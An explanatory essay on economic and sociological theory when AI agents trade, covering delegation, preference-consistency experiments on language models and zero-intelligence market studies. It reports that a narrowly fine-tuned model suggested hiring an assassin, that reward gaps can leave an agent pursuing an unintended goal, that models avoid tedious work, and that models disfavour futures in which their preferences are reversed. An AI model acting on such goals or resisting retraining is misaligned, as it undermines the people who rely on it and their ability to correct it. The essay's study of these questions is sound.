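# Economics and sociology when the main economic actors are not human

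## What do economics and sociology assume about their actors?

Economists study how people divide scarce things among competing uses, through markets, firms and governments. Sociologists study how people live in groups, including where rules come from, why most members keep to them, and how newcomers become members. Scholars in both fields built their theories from a single case, the human being. Companies are a partial exception because they buy, sell and sign contracts in their own names, but people own and run them. Software that shops, bargains and places orders without a person approving each step fits these theories less easily, because much of what scholars assumed about actors seemed too obvious to write down.

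An economic actor is anything, human or not, that makes choices about scarce resources and whose choices are binding in exchange. An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over many steps and can act, including by trading, without approval for each step. A principal is the person or organisation an agent acts for. A delegate is an agent that chooses for a principal and has no recognised interests of its own. Walmart lets customers cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200, according to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026), and an agent shopping under such a cap is a clear example of a delegate. A self-directed actor holds resources and uses them for goals that no current principal has set. An example would be a program that sells a service online, keeps the revenue and spends it on its own running costs long after its maker has lost interest.

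In economics, an equilibrium is a state in which no actor gains by changing its own behaviour alone. Two cafés on one street are in equilibrium if each would lose money by moving its price while the other's stayed the same. An equilibrium isn't necessarily a good outcome, since arms races have equilibria too. Economists usually judge outcomes by Pareto efficiency. An allocation is Pareto efficient if no feasible change could make somebody better off without making somebody else worse off. Formally, let xᵢ be what actor i receives and uᵢ(xᵢ) be how good that is in actor i's own judgement. The allocation x is Pareto efficient if no feasible alternative y gives uᵢ(yᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(xᵢ) for every i, with a strict gain for at least one of them. This is a weak test, since an allocation in which one person owns everything can pass it. According to the best-known theorem in the field, which Kenneth Arrow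 and Gérard Debreu put into modern form in the early 1950s, every market equilibrium is Pareto efficient if there is a market for everything the actors care about, nobody is big enough to move prices, and everyone could always use a little more of something.

That notation rests on the assumptions that the actors, indexed by i, can be counted and that the ends represented by each uᵢ belong to actor i.

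The other two concepts concern acting for someone else. A principal-agent problem arises when one party acts for another, wants something different, and does things the other cannot fully observe. A shop owner can't watch her manager all day, so she pays him a share of the profit. An incomplete contract is an agreement or instruction that doesn't cover every situation that can arise, and practically all contracts are incomplete. Someone who goes out for milk and finds only an expensive oat drink will guess what the household would want, and will usually guess well because they grew up around people who buy milk. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) applies this idea to AI. A developer trains an AI system by specifying a reward, which leaves situations out just as a contract does, so the system may well be optimising something that nobody can identify with certainty.

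### What usually goes unstated

Six assumptions about the actor run through both disciplines. Economists and sociologists lean on them in different places.

| Assumption | Where economists rely on it | Where sociologists rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| The actor has ends of its own | Demand theory; revealed preference, the inference of what an actor prefers from what it chooses when other options were affordable | Max Weber's definition of action as behaviour to which the actor attaches a meaning |
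| There is one mind per body, so observers can count actors | Models of competition; game theory; the hope that individual mistakes average out | Surveys, and any claim about majorities or the size of a group |
| Nobody can copy it or own it | The division between labour, which earns wages, and capital, which has owners | Status and reputation, which attach to one person with one biography |
| It tires and dies, and others can punish it | Incentive pay; deterrence through fines and lawsuits | Norms, the shared rules of behaviour that people keep up by approving and disapproving of one another |
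| It consumes, and its satisfaction is the point of production | Welfare economics; cost-benefit analysis | Studies of consumption as a mark of class |
| It grew up in a society | The filling of gaps in incomplete contracts | Socialisation, the lasting change in a member's behaviour that comes from taking part in a group |

Not every human society has met all six assumptions. Under slavery, enslaved people were both workers and property, which has never fit well into the textbook division between labour and capital.

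The assumptions can also fail separately, and the consequences depend on which one fails. A shopping delegate has no recognised ends, but its principal does, so much of demand theory may still apply if the delegate identifies those ends correctly. Punishment is less clear, because a court can fine the principal but not a delegate that owns nothing. Copying is the hardest case, because the same agent can run a million times at once, and the fact that it acts for principals does not make those copies a million separate minds, as the theory assumes.

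The last row deserves more attention than economists usually give it. Émile Durkheim argued in the 1890s that a contract works only because the parties already share rules that it doesn't contain. Economists can treat those rules as background as long as everyone in the market has them. Language models may or may not have learned enough of them from human writing to fill gaps as a colleague would. That is an empirical question for sociologists as much as for economists.

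### Three statements of the problem

Hadfield and Koh, of Johns Hopkins University and MIT, argue against simply reusing existing economic models for AI agents, even though those models describe optimisers, engineers build AI systems to optimise, and some experiments find that language models choose much as a textbook consumer would. Their first reason is that the evidence on how these systems behave is thin and goes out of date with each generation of models. Second, small differences between a person and an AI agent can grow large in equilibrium, once many agents respond to one another. Third, a system that its makers cannot inspect may not be pursuing the goal they meant to give it. Hadfield and Koh also discuss the institutions that rest on human limits. Economists explain the size of firms partly by the slowness of human communication and the human dislike of work. Courts and credit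 agencies depend on knowing who somebody is, and no comparable system of identity exists for AI agents.

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit gives a harsher version in his 2026 essay *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means software that can match people across most intellectual work.) He argues that economists reduce a very complicated world to perhaps ten numbers and a few equations. The equations are usually right, but the reduction is difficult and relies on assumptions, many of them so basic that no one lists them. For example, an economist who assumes secure property rights also assumes a state that can and will enforce them, and so makes a forecast about politics without noticing. Preferences are another example. Kulveit compares people dealing with far more capable machines to a five-year-old whose parents can usually change what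 she wants, often just by explaining things to her.

He thinks an economist can either study one part of the problem and state clearly where the model stops applying, or try to account for everything that could change the answer, including politics and military technology. He objects to narrow work that its author or readers then treat as a forecast. To illustrate the risk, he supposes that an analysis assumes the usual view on ten questions, any of which could overturn the result, and that the usual view has a 60% chance of being right on each. The analysis then holds with probability 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

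Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, gave the mildest of the three statements in a lecture in Brisbane on 17 March 2026, the Australian Treasury's *Rethinking economic foundations in an AI world* (2026). He takes eight assumptions in turn:

- technology raises productivity across the board;
- education stands in for scarce thinking ability;
- doing a task shows that one has learned it;
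- incentives keep an agent in line;
- expert advice is scarce;
- people's preferences exist before they choose, and their choices reveal them;
- good ideas are hard to find;
- countries trade according to the skills and resources within their borders.

He argues that AI makes signals unreliable. A polished essay used to be evidence of a capable student, and a purchase used to be evidence of what the buyer wanted. In each case he asks what becomes scarce instead, and his answer is often judgement or someone willing to take responsibility.

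Only two of the eight, on incentives and on preferences, directly concern who makes the choices. The others are mostly about how cheap machine thinking affects human workers, students and inventors. Leigh says nearly the same thing about delegation as Hadfield and Koh. With a human agent, the principal worries about effort. Software doesn't slack off in that sense, so the principal worries instead about whether anyone has given it the right goal. Hadfield and Koh are a little more careful, because they allow that AI agents might find ways to cheat that people can't detect.

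Under all three statements, economists must also now explain preferences rather than take them as given. The statements differ on how much existing theory will survive. Leigh thinks economists extend their frameworks far more often than they abandon them. Hadfield and Koh expect to need new methods and theories, while borrowing heavily from the existing toolkit. Kulveit thinks most existing models of a post-AGI economy are irrelevant or misleading. Some of this disagreement is probably about the settings they consider rather than about economics, since the same theory is unlikely to hold up equally well in all three. Leigh mostly has in mind a person with a software assistant. Hadfield and Koh write mainly about delegates, and leave open whether an AI agent should become a legal person, an entity that can own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. Kulveit's examples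 include machines that own capital and spend it on their own behalf.

A commenter on Kulveit's essay asked which model's conclusion would actually change, since forecasts of explosive growth or of a shrinking share of income for workers don't seem to fail just because some consumers are machines or because AI influences what people want. Kulveit replied that he had named two targets, one by Daron Acemoglu and one by Philip Trammell, and had not wanted the discussion to turn into a critique of individual papers. This only partly answers the objection, because naming a paper with a doubtful assumption doesn't show that its result depends on that assumption. The 0.6% figure also rests on the undemonstrated assumption that all ten assumptions are independent and that the result fails if any one of them is false.

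Another commenter pointed to a better example in the essay, comparative advantage, which is the principle that even a worker who is worse at everything can gain from trade because the better worker's time is limited. If the better worker is a program, its owner can start a second copy, and the human's wage cannot stay much above what the copy costs to run. The principle is still true in this case, but it does not support the comforting conclusion people usually draw from it.

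Hadfield and Koh describe, in words, what may be the clearest case of a conclusion that depends on how many independent minds are assumed. Delegates who shop for people will sometimes misjudge what their principals want, but prices can still reflect people's wants if the market is large and the mistakes are independent and average zero. Suppose that n delegates make errors with mean zero and variance σ², and that any two errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is then σ²/n + (1 − 1/n)ρσ². With ρ = 0 and a million delegates, this is almost zero. With ρ = 0.1, it stays near σ²/10 however many delegates join, so a million delegates average out their mistakes no better than ten independent people would. The conclusion about prices therefore depends on ρ, which researchers can measure.

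### How far each kind of actor exists

Much confusion comes from running together three situations: programs that follow fixed rules, delegates, and self-directed actors. They exist today on wildly different scales.

Programs that follow rules their makers wrote in advance have been trading for decades. Whether machines already make most transactions in Tokyo depends on whether one counts orders or the value traded. The best official figures cover the fastest of these programs. Japan's Financial Services Agency counted 55 registered high-speed traders at the end of June 2025 (*Trends in High-Speed Trading*, 2025). These firms placed around 75% of new orders for shares on the Tokyo Stock Exchange and around 99% of new orders for futures and options in Osaka. They accounted for much less of the value traded, 32% to 37% in Tokyo over the preceding eighteen months and between a third and a half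 in Osaka, because they withdraw so many of their orders before anyone accepts them.

These figures classify traders by speed, so they leave out slower automated trading. They also don't distinguish programs with fixed rules from programs that learn. That distinction is getting harder to draw. ESMA, the European Union's securities regulator, cited the extended use of AI in algorithmic trading when it issued guidance to national supervisors in February 2026.

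AI agents that shop for consumers are new and still rare. They bought about $20 million of goods through Link, the digital wallet of the payment company Stripe, from Black Friday to Cyber Monday in 2026, according to The New York Times' *Who Used A.I. Agents to Shop Over Black Friday?* (2026). Landymore (2026), in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*, compares this with the $40 billion in total payments that Stripe handled over the same days a year earlier, a share of 0.05%. The actual share is somewhat higher, because Link carries only part of Stripe's agent business. iProUP's *Récord de compras con agentes de IA en Black Friday* (2026) cites a broader estimate from the consultancy Bain that agents make 0.4% of online transactions worldwide, and 0.2% by value. The share is smaller still at Uber, where agents booked about 500 of some 320 million trips and orders in the last week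 of October, according to Inc. Russia (2026).

However, agent spending is growing so fast that any of these shares could be out of date within a year. According to Inc. Russia, daily agent spending through Link rose almost eighty-fold between early September and mid-November, from a base close to zero.

Surveys suggest that people are held back by reluctance to hand purchases over to an agent. The trade publisher PYMNTS found that more than half of consumers would let an agent search and compare products, but only 6% would let one buy on its own. In a survey by the consultancy Accenture, reported by Chain Store Age, 9% would let an agent complete purchases alone, while 32% would let it make the final choice within set limits if they made the payment themselves. Gartner (2026) surveyed 322 Americans and found that no more than 11% were willing to hand over the decision, even for things like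 household supplies.

Some figures are higher. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 23% trust AI to handle transactions for them, and Digiday cites a survey by the identity company Okta in which 31% said they were likely to let an agent finish a purchase without review. Some of the people who say they are "likely" to do this are probably just curious, so it is safer to ask about past behaviour. The retail software company Salesforce puts the share who have ever let an agent buy for them at about 8%, according to KTVU's *Black Friday online orders up 5% as AI, social shopping surge*. Nearly all these figures come from companies that sell payments, software or advice to retailers, and they agree on a low number even though these companies would presumably like it to be larger.

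Self-directed actors barely exist outside theory, and no statistic measures them directly. The closest figure is for payments by software agents in general. Agents made 68.3 million payments over blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies, in the third quarter of 2026, according to data from the analytics firm Allium in COINTURK's *AI alışveriş ajanları satışlarda yüzde 1 eşiğini aşamadı*. These payments totaled $3.7 million, or roughly five cents each. The data don't show whether a payment was part of a person's errand or a machine's own project. Lincoln Murr, who runs AI products at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said in the same outlet that the main obstacle to growth is that agents don't have wallets with money in them.

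## Do AI agents have preferences that economic theory can use?

When economists say that somebody prefers tea to coffee, they mean only that the person would choose tea if offered both. A preference in this sense is a ranking, whether or not the chooser enjoys anything. The theory requires only that the choices fit a certain pattern, so software can have preferences without having feelings. Whether satisfying those preferences matters morally is a separate question.

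The ranking must be complete, meaning the actor can compare any two options, even if only to call them equal. It must be transitive, so an actor that ranks A above B and B above C also ranks A above C. It must be stable over time. It must also not depend on how someone asks the question, so listing the same two options in the opposite order shouldn't change the choice. Textbooks list completeness and transitivity as axioms but often leave the other two requirements unstated, and language models do worst on those two.

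Economists can't directly observe how an agent ranks its options, so in 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed inferring the ranking from purchases. Suppose an agent shops twice for two goods. At prices (1,2) it buys the bundle (1,2), one unit of the first good and two of the second, and spends 1×1 + 2×2 = 5. At prices (2,1) it buys (2,1) and again spends 5. Each time, the other bundle would have cost only 4. If the agent always has some use for a little more, the first purchase implies that it prefers (1,2) to (2,1) and the second implies the reverse, so no stable preference explains both choices.

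A trader could profit from this with what economists call a money pump. She buys (2,1) for 4 at the first prices and sells it to the agent for 5 at the second prices. She then buys (1,2) for 4 at the second prices and sells it to the agent for 5 at the first prices. She gains 2 per round as long as the agent keeps choosing this way.

Andrews (2026) sets out the general test in *Revealed Rationality*. Purchases at known prices fit some utility function (a score that is higher for preferred bundles) if and only if they satisfy the generalised axiom of revealed preference. The axiom says that if a chain of choices ranks bundle x above bundle y, then x must have cost at least as much as y when the agent bought y. In 1967, Sydney Afriat proved the surprising half of this result, that any finite set of purchases satisfying the axiom could have been made by an agent maximising a utility function.

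Afriat also proposed a way to score shoppers whose choices are not fully consistent. The method multiplies every budget by a number e between 0 and 1, counts a bundle as affordable only if it fits the smaller budget, and finds the largest e at which the contradictions vanish. In the example, they vanish when a budget of 5 shrinks to 4, so the score is 0.8. According to *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026), this score has become the most common measure of how close choices come to perfect rationality.

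Language models did very well on early revealed-preference tests, which measure how consistent choices are. In a 2023 experiment that Andrews reviews, GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 out of 1, better than people in comparable studies, but the experiment used only two goods and not many budgets. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also raises the question of how the theory translates to language models, because it describes one agent facing explicit budgets, while researchers who test these models often treat the prompt as the budget and the generated text as the bundle.

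### Machina economicus and homo silicus

In 2015, before these tests, the computer scientists David Parkes and Michael Wellman wrote in *Science* that AI researchers were in effect trying to build *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational agent of economic theory. They called the machine version *machina economicus*. They argued that if researchers came close to succeeding, theories that fit people badly might fit machines fairly well, including theories about how to design the rules of a market. This was a natural view when an AI agent was typically a planner or a bidding program whose programmers had written down its goal.

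In 2023, the economist John Horton proposed nearly the opposite idea, *homo silicus*, a language model that stands in for a human subject because it learned from human writing. He ran classic experiments on models, such as asking whether it is fair for a hardware store to raise the price of snow shovels after a storm, and told them to adopt different political views. A model is useful for this purpose if it shares human quirks, which would be defects in *machina economicus*.

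In both cases a person supplies the preference, either a programmer through a goal or an experimenter through a prompt. Neither case covers what a language model chooses when its instructions leave the matter open, as they often do when it acts on someone's behalf. More recent experiments measure these default choices.

### Coherent rankings, unstable answers

The most influential of these studies is *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer, accepting only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders and pooled the answers. They then fitted a utility with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x) to every outcome x, so that the probability of choosing x over y was Φ((μ(x) − μ(y))/√(σ²(x) + σ²(y))), where Φ is the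 cumulative normal distribution. The fit was better for larger models. Cycles, in which x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, fell below 1% of sampled triples in the largest models, compared with the 25% that random answers would produce.

Some of the rankings were unpleasant. By their estimate, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) repeated a version of that comparison with GPT-4o. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, the model again favoured some countries. On a five-point scale with a neutral answer, it chose "no preference" for every pair of countries. A ranking that treats all lives as equal is complete and transitive, so this result is coherent in itself. The problem is that adding a neutral answer changed the ranking.

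The ten-to-one figure also needs careful interpretation because it comes from fitted curves. Mazeika and colleagues modelled the utility of saving N lives as a·ln N + b. If two countries share the slope a and differ in b by d, the implied exchange rate is e^(d/a). When an AI model's choices depend little on the number of lives saved, a is small, and even a slight preference between countries produces a very large exchange rate.

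The other experiments by Khan and colleagues are harder to explain away. They gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys, and reversed the order of the answer options or asked for a number instead of words. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries. The researchers also told models to answer as people from particular countries would. The models' answers differed from human answers about six times as much as people from different countries differed from one another, and about twice as much after the researchers optimised the prompt.

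Experiments from 2026 reproduce both patterns. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investment portfolios by answering with a single letter, without reasoning first. After they corrected for the position of the options, every model preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk, and between 86% and 100% of the chains of choices they could score were transitive. But when the two portfolios were identical, several models put nearly all their probability on one label.

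Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others also changed models' odds of choosing one of the original two over the other, although it should not have. Scores on this test ranged from 0.122 to 0.920, where 1 means no effect. Under the index's formula, a score of 0.920 means the odds changed by about 17%, and a score of 0.122 means they changed by a factor of about 15.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, challenged Mazeika and colleagues more directly. They took 100 of the original outcomes, wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive, and compared every version with 30 unrelated outcomes. An outcome that becomes more attractive should never start losing comparisons it used to win. Across 16 model configurations, models kept the full order in 59.5% of cases on average, ranging from 10.1% to 80.1%. Larger models were not reliably better.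 Letting a model reason first raised the scores of all three sizes of GPT-5.4 but lowered that of GLM-4.5.

The test is strict, since one small dip among seven versions counts as a failure, but a model that gives the same answer to all seven still passes. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning scored highest, but its curves were notably flat, and it showed a statistically clear upward trend in fewer cases than any other configuration. Some of its apparent coherence may therefore come from insensitivity to the differences between versions.

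All these experiments concern the model's own default preferences. A delegate has to estimate somebody else's preferences, and Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested that case in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. Suppose a model estimates that a user would pay at most $300 for one flight and $240 for another. It should also estimate that the user would be indifferent between them if the first cost $60 more. Six models gave answers about flights, apartments and hotels that no single set of dollar values could reproduce. Repeating the questions and averaging the answers did not remove the inconsistency. The test assumes that an item's value doesn't depend on how much money the user has left, which seems reasonable for a hotel room but less so for an apartment.

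### Why both findings can hold

Much of the conflict disappears if a model's choice depends on the order of the options as well as their content. Suppose it picks the first option whenever u₁ − u₂ + b > 0, where u₁ and u₂ are the utilities of the first and second options and b is a bonus for coming first. Then b determines the choice when the utilities are close, but when they are far apart the choices look transitive in any order. Asking in both orders and averaging, as Mazeika and colleagues did, largely cancels b and leaves a clean ranking. An experimenter who changes the format changes b, and so sees unstable choices. People's intransitive choices also concentrate among options they value almost equally.

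This can't be the whole explanation. Ajayi and colleagues found reversals even where models answered decisively. When the same models compared the seven versions of an outcome directly, they put them in the right order about 97% of the time. The comparison itself seems to affect the ranking. Andrews recommends testing consistency within one assigned role, and cites work in which giving models expert personas made their choices much less consistent. It is probably better to attribute a preference to a model together with its prompt than to the model alone.

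A model can rank outcomes consistently without working harder for the ones it ranks higher. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first confirmed that seven models had coherent rankings, which predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the models for essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and promised that a sponsor would fund some outcome if the work won a competition. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for a high-ranked one 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the models were told directly to try hard, their work won 76.8% of comparisons, so they were capable of better work. Quality fell when the promised outcome was harmful, so the models weren't simply ignoring the promise.

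Demand theory assumes only that an actor's choices fit a ranking. The theory of incentive pay also assumes that the actor works harder for what it ranks highly, and on this evidence language models don't.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, gave choices consequences in a different way, by requiring 20 models to perform the task they picked. Offered a shorter and a longer version of the same task, models chose the short one more often when the work was tedious, such as alphabetical sorting, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors. This gap was larger in more capable models. More capable models also had fewer cycles in their choices among questions to answer, with a correlation of −0.67. For occupational tasks, the correlation was only −0.25 after the researchers excluded models with a strong bias towards options in a particular position, and could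 easily have been due to chance. Wang and colleagues prefer to keep those models in, because choices that cycle are incoherent whatever the cause. Keeping them is reasonable for anyone who has to trade with the model, but makes the result less convincing as evidence that capability brings settled values, since more capable models may just be less distracted by position.

### What is the agent optimising?

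Even a perfectly coherent agent might pursue the wrong thing, because its reward has gaps, as a contract does. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield developed this analogy in 2019. They argued that designers face much the same limits as people who write contracts, who can't foresee everything and would find it too much work to describe it all. If a company rewards a robot only for moving boxes quickly, the reward doesn't cover what to do when a vase stands in the way. A human worker with the same contract would walk around the vase, because law and custom fill the gap. The robot lacks that guidance unless its designers have found a way to provide it.

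An AI agent can get a perfect score in training while pursuing a goal its designer didn't intend, as long as that goal gives the same reward as the intended one in every training situation. The two goals lead to different behaviour only later. Observing the agent's purchases doesn't reveal which goal it has either, because, as Andrews notes, many different utility functions can explain the same finite set of choices. A designer who looks at the reward and an economist who looks at the behaviour are therefore both guessing about cases they haven't observed.

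Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which researchers fine-tuned a model (trained it further on a narrow task) to write code with security holes. The model then also suggested that a user who complained about a spouse hire an assassin. The aversion to tedious work is a milder case, since developers presumably want models that will do boring jobs.

Yang and Zhai (2025) are more optimistic. In *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics*, they argue that AI agents optimise objectives set by their designers, and that anyone with access to a model's parameters can largely predict and reproduce its behaviour. But reproducing a choice is easier than predicting one in a new situation, and the assassin example is a failure of prediction. Their view fits narrow domains better. Buchanan and Foster scored portfolios as μ − β(σ² + μ²), where μ is the expected return, σ the standard deviation and β the aversion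 to risk. They fine-tuned a small Llama model towards β = 0.0045, then measured 0.00456 on menus it had not seen in training. Those menus came from the same family of portfolio choices as the training menus, so the experiment shows only that a designer can install a preference when she knows what to specify.

### Preferences that somebody can edit

Designers can choose an agent's preferences with other agents in mind. Hadfield and Koh describe a game in which principals choose their agents' reward functions before the agents bargain. Suppose two agents must split 100. If one principal expects the other's agent to settle for 30, she does best with an agent that refuses anything below 70. If both principals reason this way, the demands add up to 140 and neither gets anything. An agent's stubbornness is therefore a strategic choice, and possibly a product that somebody sells, whereas a human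 negotiator's is mostly fixed.

Economists have trouble measuring an agent's preferences when its owner can rewrite them. In the shopping example, suppose the owner had retrained the agent between the two trips. Each purchase would then fit the agent's preferences at the time, but the purchase data would be the same, so an economist who didn't know about the retraining would conclude that the agent was irrational. A demand curve estimated before an update may be of little use for forecasting demand after it. Economists also can't use the agent's own preferences to decide whether the update was an improvement, since the old and new rankings may disagree.

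The agent might also change its own preferences. It generally has a reason not to, because a future self with different goals would do less for its present ones, but Hadfield and Koh point to an exception. An agent with utility function Uₜ might adopt a different Uₜ₊₁ because the new one will serve Uₜ better, for instance if becoming truly stubborn wins it a better bargain. Standard theory can handle this if the agent keeps planning by Uₜ, but after the change it plans by Uₜ₊₁. There is little evidence on what current models would do. Mazeika and colleagues found that the stronger larger models' preferences were, the lower they ranked futures in which those preferences had reversed. The models were answering hypothetical questions, so this doesn't show that they would resist retraining.

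### Human preferences are unstable too

People fail these tests too, and economists still model them as having preferences. In a 1971 experiment by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, many people chose the safer of two bets but put a higher price on the riskier one. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to show that this result was an artefact, but they confirmed it. The dollar values that Ford and colleagues collected similarly differ depending on the kind of question asked.

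Economists deal with inconsistent choices partly by treating choice as preference plus error. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this approach to AI. It uses fifteen standard choice tests and a model in which an AI is more likely, but not certain, to choose better options and sometimes answers purely at random. The approach has worked well for people. Ford and colleagues cite evidence that serious violations of transitivity are rare in humans once the analysis allows for noise.

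The reply is good for individual choices. An agent doesn't need to be more consistent than a person for demand theory to be useful, and on budget tests like the one given to GPT-3.5, it may well be more consistent. The reply is weaker for markets, because copies of one model share a position bias, and such correlated errors don't average out in a large market.

A seller can also test an offer on a copy of an agent's model ten thousand times, with different wording and different decoys, and use whichever version sells best. Human shoppers have some protection from this because experimenting on them is slow and they remember being cheated. An agent needs other protection, such as a developer who removes the bias or a principal who keeps the agent's instructions and model secret.

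## Can a market set good prices when no trader is a person?

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Hayek argued that prices let people act on knowledge that nobody holds in full. Each person knows only a small part of the facts about wants and resources, such as how badly one factory needs tin. If one mind had all the facts, dividing up the resources would be mere calculation. When a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a new use for tin, the price rises, and people around the world use less of it without knowing which caused the rise.

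Hayek's argument requires participants who know what a thing is worth to them, and some way of turning that knowledge into offers. He had people in mind, but his argument doesn't require them to understand the market. Software can plausibly make the offers, but if it is a delegate, its principal still has to supply the knowledge of what the thing is worth.

A market can move goods from the sellers with the lowest costs to the buyers who value them most. It can also settle on a price near equilibrium, where the amount on offer equals the amount buyers want. An outsider deciding whether to open a new tin mine sees only the price. The simplest software traders are much better at allocating goods than at finding the right price.

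### Traders that bid at random

In the late 1950s the economist Vernon Smith began studying markets in the laboratory. He privately told each student buyer what a unit was worth to her and each seller what a unit would cost him, then rewarded them according to the difference between that figure and the price at which they traded. Anyone could call out a bid (an offer to buy) or an ask (an offer to sell) at any time, and anyone could accept one. Almost every major financial market uses this format, the continuous double auction. *Studies of interactions between human traders and Algorithmic Trading Systems* (De Luca, Szostek and colleagues, 2011), a review for the British government, reports that small groups of beginners typically captured close to 100% of the possible gains after one or two rounds.

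In 1993 Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder replaced the student traders with programs that chose prices at random. Sunder (2022) recalls in *The Importance of Structural Rationality* that he doubted press reports blaming computer trading for the stock market crash of 1987, so he taught a course in which students traded by hand and then wrote programs to trade for them. The students wanted to compete against a program of his, and he and Gode wrote one in a single line of code. Each seller asked a random price between its cost and $200, and each buyer bid a random price between zero and its value. These traders had no memory, did not learn and did not try to maximise profit.

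The theoretical equilibrium price was between $82 and $86. In a market of six buyers and six sellers, the programs' prices moved towards that range but were more scattered than the students' prices. The programs captured about 99% of the possible gains, almost the same as the students. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a bug that would explain this and found many, but none of them mattered. In the published experiment, they also ran random traders that could make losing trades, and those traders' prices looked random.

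A small example shows how the ban on losses affects the total gain from trade. Three buyers value a good at 10, 8 and 6, and three sellers have costs of 3, 5 and 9. The largest possible total gain is 10, when the buyers at 10 and 8 get the units that cost 3 and 5. At any price between 6 and 8, exactly those four want to trade. If the trades happen in an unlucky order, the buyer at 6 trades with the seller at 3, for a joint gain of 3, and then the buyer at 10 trades with the seller at 5, for a gain of 5. The remaining buyer, at 8, and seller, at 9, can't trade without a loss, so the total is 8. The worst possible total with the ban is 7, when all three sellers sell. Without the ban, everyone eventually trades with someone, so the total is always 7.

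Random bidding also makes the valuable trades more likely. If asks can go up to 20, a random bid from the buyer at 10 covers a random ask from the seller at 3 about 14% of the time, but covers one from the seller at 9 less than 0.5% of the time. If random pairs keep meeting until no deal is left, the expected total gain is about 9.3 out of a possible 10.

### How much of this comes from the rules?

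Sunder concludes that a market's efficiency comes mostly from its rules. In his analysis, the main problem is displacement, as when the buyer at 6 took a unit that should have gone to the buyer at 8. Resale would fix this, but the rules of the experiments forbid it. He and Gode calculated how bad displacement can get when one buyer values the good highly and an unlimited number of others value it less. Handing out the unit at random almost never gets it to the right buyer, and efficiency can fall to zero. If bidders must honour their bids and the highest bid wins, expected efficiency is at least 75%, even with random bids. Letting sellers quote prices as well raises the minimum to 81%. Collecting bids for a while before matching them is also more efficient than selling to the first acceptable bidder.

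Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, object that the most important rule, the ban on trading at a loss, describes the traders rather than the market. It assumes they are rational enough to refuse a bad deal. An exchange can stop a buyer from spending money she doesn't have, but it can't stop her from paying more than the good is worth to her, because it has no information about that value. Gjerstad and Shachat point out that Leonid Hurwicz, Roy Radner and Stanley Reiter had already shown in 1975 that random proposals lead to a Pareto efficient allocation if everyone refuses losing trades.

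They seem to be right, but when the trader is a delegate, someone else can impose the limit. A principal can tell a shopping agent never to pay more than $60 for a pair of headphones, and the agent's software can enforce that without the agent using any judgement. But the principal has to know that the headphones are worth $60 to her, which is the kind of scattered knowledge Hayek wrote about. Gode and Sunder's programs got that knowledge from the experimenters.

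Gjerstad and Shachat also deny that the random traders' prices converge. The typical standard deviation of prices within a round was 8.53 for random traders and 1.70 for people. Cliff and Bruten (1997), in *Zero is Not Enough*, had already found that when supply and demand are asymmetric, random traders' average price can be far from equilibrium, by a predictable amount.

For example, suppose ten sellers can each supply a unit at a cost of 5, and five buyers each value a unit at 10. Competition among the excess sellers should push the price down to 5. But random sellers don't deliberately undercut one another, so if pairs meet at random, they trade at prices anywhere between 5 and 10, with an average of 7.5. All five buyers still get a unit and the total gain is as large as it can be, although De Luca and colleagues write that markets like this would also score badly on efficiency. The price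 is too high, however, and could lead an outsider with costs of 6 to build a factory that nobody needs.

Cliff and Bruten therefore designed slightly cleverer traders, called ZIP ("zero-intelligence plus"). A ZIP seller with a cost of $2.00 and a profit margin of 10% asks $2.20, and it raises or lowers the margin in response to what happens in the market. ZIP traders' prices were much closer to human ones. Gjerstad's software traders use past bids and asks to estimate how likely others are to accept each price. The standard deviation of their prices was 1.74, almost the same as for people. In these small markets, software that learns a little from public data finds prices about as well as people do.

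Models with random traders can still explain some features of real exchanges. Farmer, Patelli and Zovko tested one on London Stock Exchange data in *The Predictive Power of Zero Intelligence in Financial Markets*. It explained 96% of the variation between stocks in the gap between the best bid and the best ask.

A trader can also make money without helping to find the price, and a program that is profitable for one trader can badly damage the market if everybody uses it. Todd Kaplan's program, known as Kaplan's Sniper, won a trading contest at the Santa Fe Institute in the early 1990s by making no offers until the best bid and the best ask were close together, and then taking the deal. It relied on prices that other traders had found. In a market of only Snipers, nobody makes an offer until time has almost run out, and the price never settles.

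### People against software

Das, Hanson and colleagues at IBM (2001) were the first to put people and software in the same experimental market. In *Agent-human interactions in the continuous double auction*, they ran six sessions with equal numbers of each. They made the programs wait at least a second between actions so that people could take part. People still earned only 87.6% of what they would have earned if every trade had been at the equilibrium price. The programs earned 102.6%, because part of their profit came at the people's expense.

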